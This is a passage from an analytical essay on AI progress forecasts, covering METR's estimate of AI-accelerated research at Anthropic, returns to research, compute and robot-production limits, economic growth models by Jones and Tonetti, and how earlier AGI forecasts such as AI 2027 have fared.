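Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too.

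thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger. That may be right, but METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR also lists possible errors in both directions. It may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated it because some growth rates had recently risen further.

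Lifland and colleagues brought forward their dates for automated AI research in response to the estimate, calculating that the speed-up was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. But a doubling at one company doesn't show that the acceleration will continue without more chips and research staff, both of which were still increasing while METR collected its data.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

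Because ideas become harder to find, a one-off gain in research output speeds up progress only temporarily. With a fixed number of chips and people, progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds more to research output than the next improvement requires.

Economists can express this as a rate of return, *r*. It is the number of times research output doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. Above 1, the process accelerates by itself. Below 1, it slows down. In a simple model where *r* stays constant, each doubling of research speed takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before:

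| Return *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

A return just above the threshold of 1 makes little difference. At 1.07, ten doublings take only about a year less than at exactly 1. A takeoff as sharp as the one in *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, requires a return of about 2. Lifland's median for that ratio in December 2025 was 1.2, which corresponds to a return of roughly 0.8.

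### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI must improve in two separate ways to pass the threshold. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Earlier models combined the two, which implies that enough first-year students could replace one brilliant researcher.

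If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of research tasks, people still have to do the rest, which limits research output. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour that can do half of all research tasks multiplies output by at most 5.9. If it can do 90% of them, the maximum is a factor of about 370. AI that learns more tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same chips over all of them. If those chips can run the equivalent of ten AI workers for every human researcher, output can't exceed 11 times the human level, however many tasks the AI can do.

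Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives a return of 1.07 (0.92 / 0.86).

The estimate of the return on capability uses METR's time horizons. If longer tasks make up a steadily smaller share of research work, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Only 46% of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more training compute, which an AI company can't rely on if its chips are fixed. With these adjustments, the return is 3.45.

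Both returns are above 1, but the return for efficiency is only just above it. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, research accelerates by itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Available estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

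The high estimate of the return on capability is uncertain because it relies on METR's tests. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks imply that its models' 80% horizon doubled only every 19 months. With that rate, Tadepalli's formula gives a return of about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which gives a return of 3. So if research needs reliable work on long tasks, capability could be the bottleneck. A direct count of automated tasks would help resolve this, but Anthropic, which has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, publishes only totals.

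In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues also distinguished capability from efficiency. They mainly measured how research responds to AI overall, and made fewer assumptions about individual tasks. They found that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. This is compatible with both METR's estimate and Tadepalli's result. A weak loop still speeds up research while compute and staff keep growing, and Tadepalli's result concerns what eventually happens if past rates of improvement continue.

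Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to train new AI models and run experiments. It therefore can't show whether automated researchers would run short of chips, which depends on how fast compute can grow.

### Why growth in compute has to slow

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold, so developers can't keep up their pace indefinitely. Money is not yet the obstacle, since the $200 billion of hardware that Epoch AI forecasts for the largest training run of 2030 is only about 0.6% of US GDP. But the LEAP panel forecasts that AI's share of US electricity will rise sevenfold by 2030 and then less than double over the following decade, which implies that growth in compute will slow sharply after 2030.

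Revenue has grown fast enough to pay for the expansion so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, which would speed up combined growth even if neither company's own growth sped up.

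No company can keep multiplying its spending for long once that spending is large compared with the economy. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it tripled that every year, it would spend $450 billion in 2028, about $4 trillion in 2030 and more than the present US GDP in 2032. If spending grew 2.2-fold a year, it would only reach the limit later, since it would still be about 18% of present US GDP in 2032.

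After that point, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 2% a year and chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year, compute grows 1.33-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes eight years, compared with less than a year and a half when compute grows fivefold a year. Even if the economy grew by 10% a year, a tenfold increase would take more than six years.

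Sevilla expects a model to automate all cognitive work by 2034. If training it takes a hundred times the compute of the largest run of 2030, then even after four years of falling chip prices the hardware would cost about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of present US GDP. By 2040, the same hardware would cost about $1.5 trillion. A developer could spend less by diverting chips it already owned from other uses, but it could do so only once.

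### Experiments or researchers

The effect of this slowdown depends on where better algorithms come from. If they come mainly from large experiments, as Sevilla and Edelman think, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. If better researchers can learn much more from the same experiments, as the AI Futures Project thinks, automated researchers could keep progress going despite the slowdown.

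The disagreement is about how well research labour can substitute for computing power. The next table assumes that the two matter equally at first and that AI then multiplies labour while the chips stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
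| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, increasing labour a thousandfold achieves barely more than increasing it tenfold. At an elasticity of 2, it achieves about 60 times as much as the tenfold increase. The available estimates don't rule out either case. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) and notes that published estimates range from no substitution at all to an elasticity above 1.

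METR's investigation provides some evidence that researchers matter. Progress at Anthropic accelerated although growth in training compute did not, and METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so the data don't show how its researchers would manage with a nearly fixed supply.

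The employees' own estimates of AI's help suggest the opposite. Suppose AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculated. If research labour also became 1.7 times as productive, doubling labour would double the pace of progress. But if labour became four times as productive and progress still sped up only 1.7 times, doubling the pace would take about six times as much labour. If the October polls are right and labour became 12 times as productive, it would take about 26 times as much.

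The polls probably exaggerate how much AI raises productivity. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers this very unlikely. The larger the true gain in labour, the less of it has turned into faster progress, but the extreme figures are too doubtful to be more than weak evidence that experiments are the limit. They are also poor support for an explosion.

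### What happens if both forces act together

The share of progress that comes from algorithms gives a rough way to combine the effects of AI speeding up research and compute growing more slowly. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute accounts for 54%. The horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. For AI to make total progress 1.7 times as fast while compute grew at its usual rate, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 times as fast.

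The table shows what would happen if growth in training compute then fell from fivefold to 1.33-fold a year. Where experiments limit algorithmic progress, it slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

| AI's effect on research | What limits algorithmic progress | Pace compared with the trend since 2023 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | Researchers | 0.56 | 7.7 months |
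| No speed-up | Experiments | 0.18 | 24 months |
| Algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast | Researchers | 1.26 | 3.4 months |
| Algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast | Experiments | 0.30 | 14 months |

With the same speed-up and the same slowdown in compute growth, progress in the 2030s could be a quarter faster or 70% slower than the recent trend. These figures assume that the split between algorithms and compute also applies to Anthropic's models. Tadepalli considers any share for algorithms between 31% and 71% plausible. The figures also assume that the speed-up stays constant. If the return on research is well above 1, the speed-up would keep growing and soon outweigh the slower growth in compute.

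### How a slowdown spreads out the forecast

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should give a milestone a higher chance in the years before the slowdown than in the years after it. Suppose the chance is 10% a year from 2027 until 2032 and 3% a year from then on, provided each time that the milestone hasn't already arrived:

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Running total |
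|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 2029 | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| 2030 | 7.3% | 34.4% |
| 2031 | 6.6% | 41.0% |
| 2032 | 1.8% | 42.7% |
| 2033–2039 | 11.0% | 53.7% |
| 2040–2049 | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| 2050–2099 | 26.7% | 92.6% |
| 2100 or later | 7.4% | 100% |

The milestone has a 41% chance of arriving in the five years before 2032, an average of about 8% a year. It has a less than 13% chance of arriving in the eight years from 2032 to 2039, or about 1.6% a year. The chance falls gradually at first because each year the milestone is a little more likely to have arrived already, then drops abruptly when the yearly rate changes.

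The slowdown affects the late dates much more than the median. If the chance stayed at 10% a year, the median would be mid-2033 and the cumulative probability would reach 90% in 2048. The drop to 3% delays the median by only four years, to mid-2037, but delays the 90% date to 2090.

It also changes the forecast if the milestone has not been reached by the start of 2032. The median would then be about six and a half years away at 10% a year, but almost 23 years away, in late 2054, at 3% a year. A forecaster could therefore expect the milestone in the 2030s today and, with the same assumptions, expect it in the 2050s five years later.

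## Physical work, bottlenecks and the returns to more intelligence

Even if AI can do every cognitive task by about 2035, people will still have to wire buildings, drive lorries and look after patients until robots can do that work well and cheaply. Growth will then depend on how much the remaining physical work limits output, how fast companies can build robots, and how much science speeds up when research no longer needs human thought.

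### Output when AI does part of the work

Sevilla's estimate that remote-only tasks take up 30% of American working time is close to a figure from his organisation, Epoch AI. Its essay *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to classify every job task in a US government database, and found that people could do 34% of the tasks remotely, though this is a share of tasks rather than hours. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, so AI without robots would change many jobs but could take over few of them completely. The remote jobs also pay well. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman, which the essay discusses, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for about 46% of all wages.

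How much output rises when AI takes over such a share depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that output requires many equally important tasks, and that AI makes a share *f* of them free and unlimited. If the elasticity *s* is below 1 and the displaced workers don't move to other tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 − *f*)^(*s*/(*s* − 1)).

If they all move to the remaining tasks, it rises by a factor of

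(1 − *f*)^(1/(*s* − 1)).

Moving helps because the same workforce then covers fewer tasks, so each one gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour.

With *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, output rises 1.43 times if displaced workers don't move and 2.04 times if they do. If the rise is spread over ten years, it adds about 3.6 or 7.4 percentage points to annual growth. The table shows results for other elasticities. These are illustrative figures based on Epoch AI's 30%, not published forecasts.

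| Elasticity of substitution | Output if displaced workers don't move | Extra growth per year | Output if they all move | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 times | 0.9% | 1.56 times | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.17 times | 1.5% | 1.66 times | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 3.6% | 2.04 times | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.92 times | 11.3% | 4.16 times | 15.3% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, total growth would be between 5.7% and 9.5%, including the usual 2%. Growth would reach Sevilla's 10% only if nearly all the displaced office workers found useful physical work, or if tasks substituted for one another more easily. The boost would also end once AI had taken over the 30%.

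Edelman thinks AI could make it much easier for workers to move. On Epoch AI's podcast, she described an untrained person holding up a phone while AI watches through the camera and shows how to do each step of a skilled manual job. Sevilla expected less from this because people are hard to relocate and there are only so many machines for them to operate. The formula leaves out this shortage of machines because it treats labour as the only input. If the stock of machines and buildings stays fixed and its owners receive 40% of income, the gains at an elasticity of 0.5 shrink from 1.43 to 1.22 times and from 2.04 to 1.44 times.

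### The weak-links papers

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of one weak link, a rubber seal that failed in the cold. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and calculate that free and unlimited software would enlarge the US economy by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of GDP.

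They also consider unlimited output of all cognitive tasks, which they assume account for a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by 19% (the paper prints 18%) if displaced workers don't move to other work. If they all took up physical tasks and the quantity of machines stayed the same, the gain would be about 48%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more pessimistic example from a journal article by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

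Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computers as evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income spent on computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If companies could easily replace other inputs with computing, they would have spent a growing share of their income on it as its price fell. However, those computers could do only certain tasks. AI that kept learning new ones could earn a rising share of income even if the elasticity between tasks stayed low.

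The paper then models automation over time. Better technology lets companies automate more tasks, the extra output pays for more research, and the research improves the technology. Since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If that continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the present trend.

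In a much faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a lecture he gave in May, showed higher growth rates for this version than the March paper did:

| Growth per year if all machines improve like computers | Start | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
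| Jones, May 2026 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

Growth starts too high on both paths, since the US economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year. If machines began to improve this fast around 2030, ten years later than in the simulation, growth would reach 13% around 2050. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, though a real economy would reach physical limits first.

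The history behind these paths is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much of the work machines had taken over by various dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". The answers put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast as these answers imply, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The growth rates therefore depend on this history, though the basic argument about bottlenecks doesn't.

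### Whether the weak links will last

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger thinks Jones's model would give a similar result if it assumed that robots will match a typical human at general physical work around the end of this decade. Human labour would then stop being the weak link, and things like energy would limit growth instead.

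In this formula, automating the last few tasks has a large effect on output. At an elasticity of 0.3, if displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 2.7 times its original level when AI makes 90% of tasks free and 7.2 times when it makes 99% free. If machines can do every task, growth depends mainly on how productive they are and how fast the economy can build them.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The evidence for that date is thin. The blogger extends METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, to physical work, and points to research robots that have learned dexterous movements. But software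 can attempt a coding problem thousands of times an hour at no risk, while a robot practising wiring can damage a building. Jones cites self-driving cars, which were still in development more than 20 years after a 2005 competition sponsored by the US defence research agency.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the Jones and Tonetti model without requiring robots to arrive so soon. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because the scarcest work would pay best. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that investment can multiply. They couldn't do the physical tasks themselves, but they could help to design machines that do. It is unclear how soon this would matter, and Coey concedes that such extensions are much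 easier to suggest than to build.

Epoch AI's remote-work essay challenges the low elasticity. In early 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that drop could have come from people who stopped working. The essay also cites an analysis of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raised the likely value to about 4. At an elasticity of 10, automating remote work would make the economy more than ten times as large. At 0.5, which Epoch AI considers pessimistic, GDP would still double if half of the displaced workers moved to other tasks.

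Neither kind of evidence justifies an elasticity of 10. Most people who went home in 2020 kept doing the same tasks in a different place, so this shows that their work could already be done remotely, not that it could replace work on a building site. The essay acknowledges this interpretation. Skilled work isn't the same as remote work either, since surgeons and electricians are skilled but work in person. An elasticity that holds when companies replace a few workers may also be far too high when remote labour grows a thousandfold and physical labour hardly grows. An elasticity somewhat below 1 is more plausible for the years before robots are common.

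Data from before 2035 could narrow the range. Economists could track total spending on a fixed set of tasks that AI has made very cheap, such as translation. If that spending falls as a share of the economy while the amount of work grows, the elasticity is low. Wage data would also help, because electricians and carers should earn more relative to office workers if physical work is the bottleneck. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining and relicensing can explain, which would be a sign that AI is moving into the harder work.

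### Robot costs and production

Edelman's impression in 2025 was that a humanoid robot cost between $100,000 and $1 million and worked less well than a person. She said on Epoch AI's podcast that the interest alone would be well above the minimum wage. At 5% interest, this is true only in the upper part of her range. Annual interest would be $50,000 on a $1 million robot and $5,000 on a $100,000 robot, while a full-time job at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour pays about $15,000 a year.

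A $100,000 robot that lasted five years would cost roughly $25,000 a year, including interest but not electricity or repairs. That is less than many employers pay for one worker, and a robot could work more than one shift. Limited ability is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost for robots at the bottom of the price range.

At $100,000 each, a million robots would cost $100 billion, and 100 million would cost $10 trillion, or about 30% of US GDP. A hundred million is about 60% of the number of people in the US workforce, but if each robot worked 20 hours a day, together they would supply as many hours as 350 million people working 40 hours a week. At $20,000 each, $10 trillion would buy 500 million robots.

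Sevilla compared robots with cars but gave world car production as about 100,000 a year. The actual figure is roughly 90 million vehicles, including trucks. Making 100,000 robots a year would therefore be a tiny industry by comparison, and 100 million robots would be little more than a year's output for an industry the size of today's car makers. The comparison shows that factories can turn out complex machines in such numbers. But car makers took about a century to reach that scale, and how quickly robot makers could do so is the main uncertainty:

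| Yearly growth in robot production | Years to go from 10,000 to 90 million robots a year | Date reached if production starts in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4 | 2039 |
| Threefold | 8 | 2043 |
| Twofold | 13 | 2048 |

Edelman thought it reasonable that the world could go from its first 10,000 robots to 100 million in three years. Under her rule for AI infrastructure, where each tenfold build-out takes a year longer than the one before, those four tenfold increases would take ten years. She expects robot production to avoid such delays because robots would help to build more robots, and suggested that 100,000 might be enough to speed up production noticeably. Sevilla thought this would not happen until robots did at least as much of the work in robot production as people do.

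An early start would help as much as fast growth. Sevilla wondered whether investors would build factories before AI was good enough to run the robots. Edelman replied that by then an AI company could pay for a $100 billion trial out of its revenue and expand if it worked. If the trial began in 2030 instead of 2035, threefold growth would bring production to the scale of the car industry by about 2038, when she and Sevilla imagine there being hundreds of millions of robots.

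The most useful evidence before 2035 will be how many hours robots work unsupervised for customers who keep paying for them. Sales figures alone would be misleading, since laboratories and enthusiasts also buy robots. If Bayesian Investor is right, robots should be rewiring old buildings at a profit by the early 2030s. If paid hours are only doubling each year from a low base by then, robots will do little to raise economic growth before the mid-2040s.

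### A thousand times as many researchers

Edelman puts more weight on research than on robots. Once AI can do a scientist's thinking, companies could quickly run the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers. On Epoch AI's podcast, she first suggested that this could be like skipping ahead a decade or two. When Sevilla called that wild, she lowered her estimate to an average of perhaps three years of extra progress, with a decade in the fields that respond most.

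A long decline in research productivity is the main reason for caution. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that, across the economy, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Critics object that the four researchers define an "idea" inconsistently across their work. The rate of decline also varies widely by field. They estimate that the research effort needed to keep the same pace rises by about 15% with each doubling of chip density, but at least 64-fold with a doubling of corn or soybean yields.

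Yet even if ideas get sharply harder to find, progress could jump far more than Edelman suggested. Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of equation for research as Korinek and colleagues, but in theirs each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard instead of about seven. If technology grows by 1% a year today and research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold, their equation implies about 115 years of progress at today's pace in the first year and about 23 in the second.

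Their simulations contain no such jump because they measure research effort in units of output, which cover laboratories, materials and equipment as well as thinking. AI would multiply only the thinking. Under the same bottleneck formula, if thinking makes up half of research and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited thinking at most doubles research output as long as the other inputs stay the same. Thinking would have to make up two thirds of research for output to triple and 90% for it to rise tenfold. Jones adds that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, but that limit would disappear if AI could do every cognitive task.

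Edelman argued that AI could make experiments more plentiful as well as better planned. Suppose the best design is one of a million, and each round of testing yields three bits of information, enough to cut the candidates to an eighth. Finding the best design would take about seven rounds in sequence, but a company that could afford to test all million at once would need only one round. She thought this might cost tens of billions of dollars, or perhaps $100 billion, which a large AI company could afford. Earlier in the conversation, Sevilla had argued that engineers improve a machine mostly by building a version, watching people use it and fixing what goes wrong. Testing a million versions at once can't reveal faults that appear only after months of use.

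Medicine faces a similar limit. Suppose a drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials. Instant design would shorten the total from ten years to eight, however many AI researchers worked on it. With enough patients and clinics, more researchers could start many more trials at once, but the results of trials that began in 2035 would still arrive in 2043. Software and chip design can use automated researchers much sooner because a test may take only minutes or weeks. The Conversable Economist post also notes that better health could matter more to people than faster growth, and much of that benefit would not show up in GDP.

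Sevilla noted that doubling the research workforce seems to bring only modest gains, and asked why AI researchers should be different. If more scientists were so valuable, governments and companies should already be training far more of them. Edelman called this objection valid, but thought the cost of the labour needed to run experiments might explain the modest gains. AI that guided less skilled workers through laboratory tasks could lower that cost.

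AI Frontiers proposes judging whether automated research is working by patents per dollar of research spending, the time from a project's start to its first patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. Patents are the least reliable of these, because AI also makes applications easier to write. A better sign would be research output that rises with spending on computing power while the number of scientists stays the same. If Edelman is right, fields with quick tests should show this pattern well before 2035. If even those fields gain only a little, slower fields are unlikely to deliver a decade of progress in a year.

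### Smarter researchers

AI much more intelligent than any person might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would. Edelman considers this a bigger uncertainty than the supply of robots. Sevilla guessed that if everyone were as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, the world might move twice as fast but not a hundred times as fast, and Edelman agreed. She was less sure what would happen if that population then used its ability to make itself smarter still.

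Sevilla doubts that greater intelligence would do much to improve the choice of experiments. He suspects that there is a limit to how good that choice can be, and that a million good scientists would get close to it, with others able to see that the chosen design was sensible. This seems plausible where the possible experiments are well known and the results are noisy, but less so where progress depends on noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question, because a larger team with the same assumptions may never notice.

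Human experience can't settle how large the returns to more intelligence would be, because the range of human ability is narrow compared with what AI might reach. Edelman noted that society might spend a tenth of its income on doubling the number of top researchers if they were valuable enough, but it doesn't. But nobody knows how to train such people on demand, and the low spending may reflect that difficulty more than the value of their work.

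Researchers could test directly, before 2035, whether smarter AI still speeds up laboratory research. Several generations of AI models could each choose experiments for the same laboratory, with the same budget and equipment, in fields such as battery materials or enzyme design. If the newest model finds several times as many useful results as one from two years earlier, greater intelligence is still speeding up research. If successive models score far higher on reasoning tests but find useful results at nearly the same rate, the experiments themselves are the limit, and growth after 2035 will depend more on laboratories and robots than on smarter AI.

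## How earlier long-range forecasts have turned out

By most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its date has yet proved correct, and a few early dates have already passed. Forecasters' records otherwise consist of predictions that could be checked sooner, about things like computing power, test scores and AI companies' revenue.

### Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

One long-standing way to forecast AGI is to estimate when computers will perform as many operations per second as the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, all expected AGI at about that time. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 survey of forecasting methods, Moravec first predicted AGI for 2010 and later changed the date to 2040.

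Because a computer as fast as a brain is not much use without the right software, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a brain-like system and how far improved algorithms would reduce that requirement. Tom Davidson set the requirement in the same way but accounted for AI speeding up its own development. He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Epoch AI's GATE model does the same.

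| Forecaster or model | Date of forecast | Predicted date of AGI | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil and Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 (median) | Not yet due |
| Davidson's model, original inputs | When built | 2040 | Replaced by earlier dates |
| Davidson's model, updated inputs | By December 2025 | Late 2020s or early 2030s (median) | Not yet due |
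| GATE, median inputs | By December 2025 | 2034 | Not yet due |

Davidson's original inputs for compute and algorithms were both too low, and correcting them moved the date about a decade earlier. Such forecasts are very sensitive to their inputs. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times today's effective compute, which is ten tenfold steps. AGI is 20 years away if effective compute grows tenfold every two years, but only ten years away if it grows tenfold every year. Forecasters can correct an error in the growth rate within a few years by watching what companies build. But an error of three tenfold steps in the requirement moves the date by three to six years at these growth rates, and nobody can detect it until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes without it.

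The AI Futures Project considers this method's record surprisingly good, especially compared with what most people expected when Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg made their forecasts. The three deserve credit for seeing decades ago that computing power would matter so much, but their dates look good only if AGI arrives soon, as the AI Futures Project expects. If it arrives in 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will have been nearly right 30 years in advance, but if it arrives in 2050, all three will have been too early and Cotra's median will be accurate. Moravec's two dates also differ by 30 years, although he made the forecasts only 11 years apart.

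### *AI 2027* compared with events

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it made numerical predictions for particular months. Its publisher did so in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, the graders compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario. A score of 100% means that events kept pace, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. These are some of the results:

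| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on the bug-fixing test had been 72% when the scenario appeared, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Total compute grew mostly on pace, but the graders doubted that any company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

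Overall, the graders put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, so the graders averaged the scores within each category before combining the categories. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the 65% figure because they were mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, not how much compute companies will have.

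At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Slower growth in compute and staff would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2026 and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Two of the low scores partly reflect problems with the original forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the *AI 2027* model that matched the scenario's dates. Coding uplift scored badly mainly because METR's trial with experienced developers, published after the scenario, led the graders to lower their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was therefore about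 the same as their original estimate for the start.

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, which is a reason for caution. It published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and the results, so outsiders can recalculate those scores. Its judgement that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions are on pace is harder to verify. Outside assessments are scarce, and some depend on the group's scores. In the comments on one assessment, published on Second Thoughts, a grader explained that the 80% cited for revenue was actually an average of revenue and valuation. Revenue alone was ahead of the forecast.

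The grading also covers only the least unusual part of the scenario, before AI begins doing most AI research. The group expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell whether the resulting acceleration would begin in 2027.

In 2021, before the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo described what he expected from AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* considers that forecast remarkably accurate, though its author helped to write *AI 2027*. It notes that he overestimated AI's use in persuasion. It also notes that he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

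Kokotajlo's forecast is still only one success, and people noticed it because it succeeded. If 200 people had published five-year forecasts and each had a 2% chance of doing that well by luck, about four would now have an impressive record.

### Survey forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, but not always. In the 2025 edition of the open survey whose respondents expected AGI around 2030, participants predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The AI Futures Project found that the same participants underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd, however, found that forecasters usually underestimated AI's abilities too.

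Forecasters predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved, but Epoch AI argues that this shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task before 2030 had tended to predict higher scores than the rest, so the results count a little more against them.

Some prominent individuals did worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside evaluation of forecasts about that year, lists several confident claims that proved false. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his project would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

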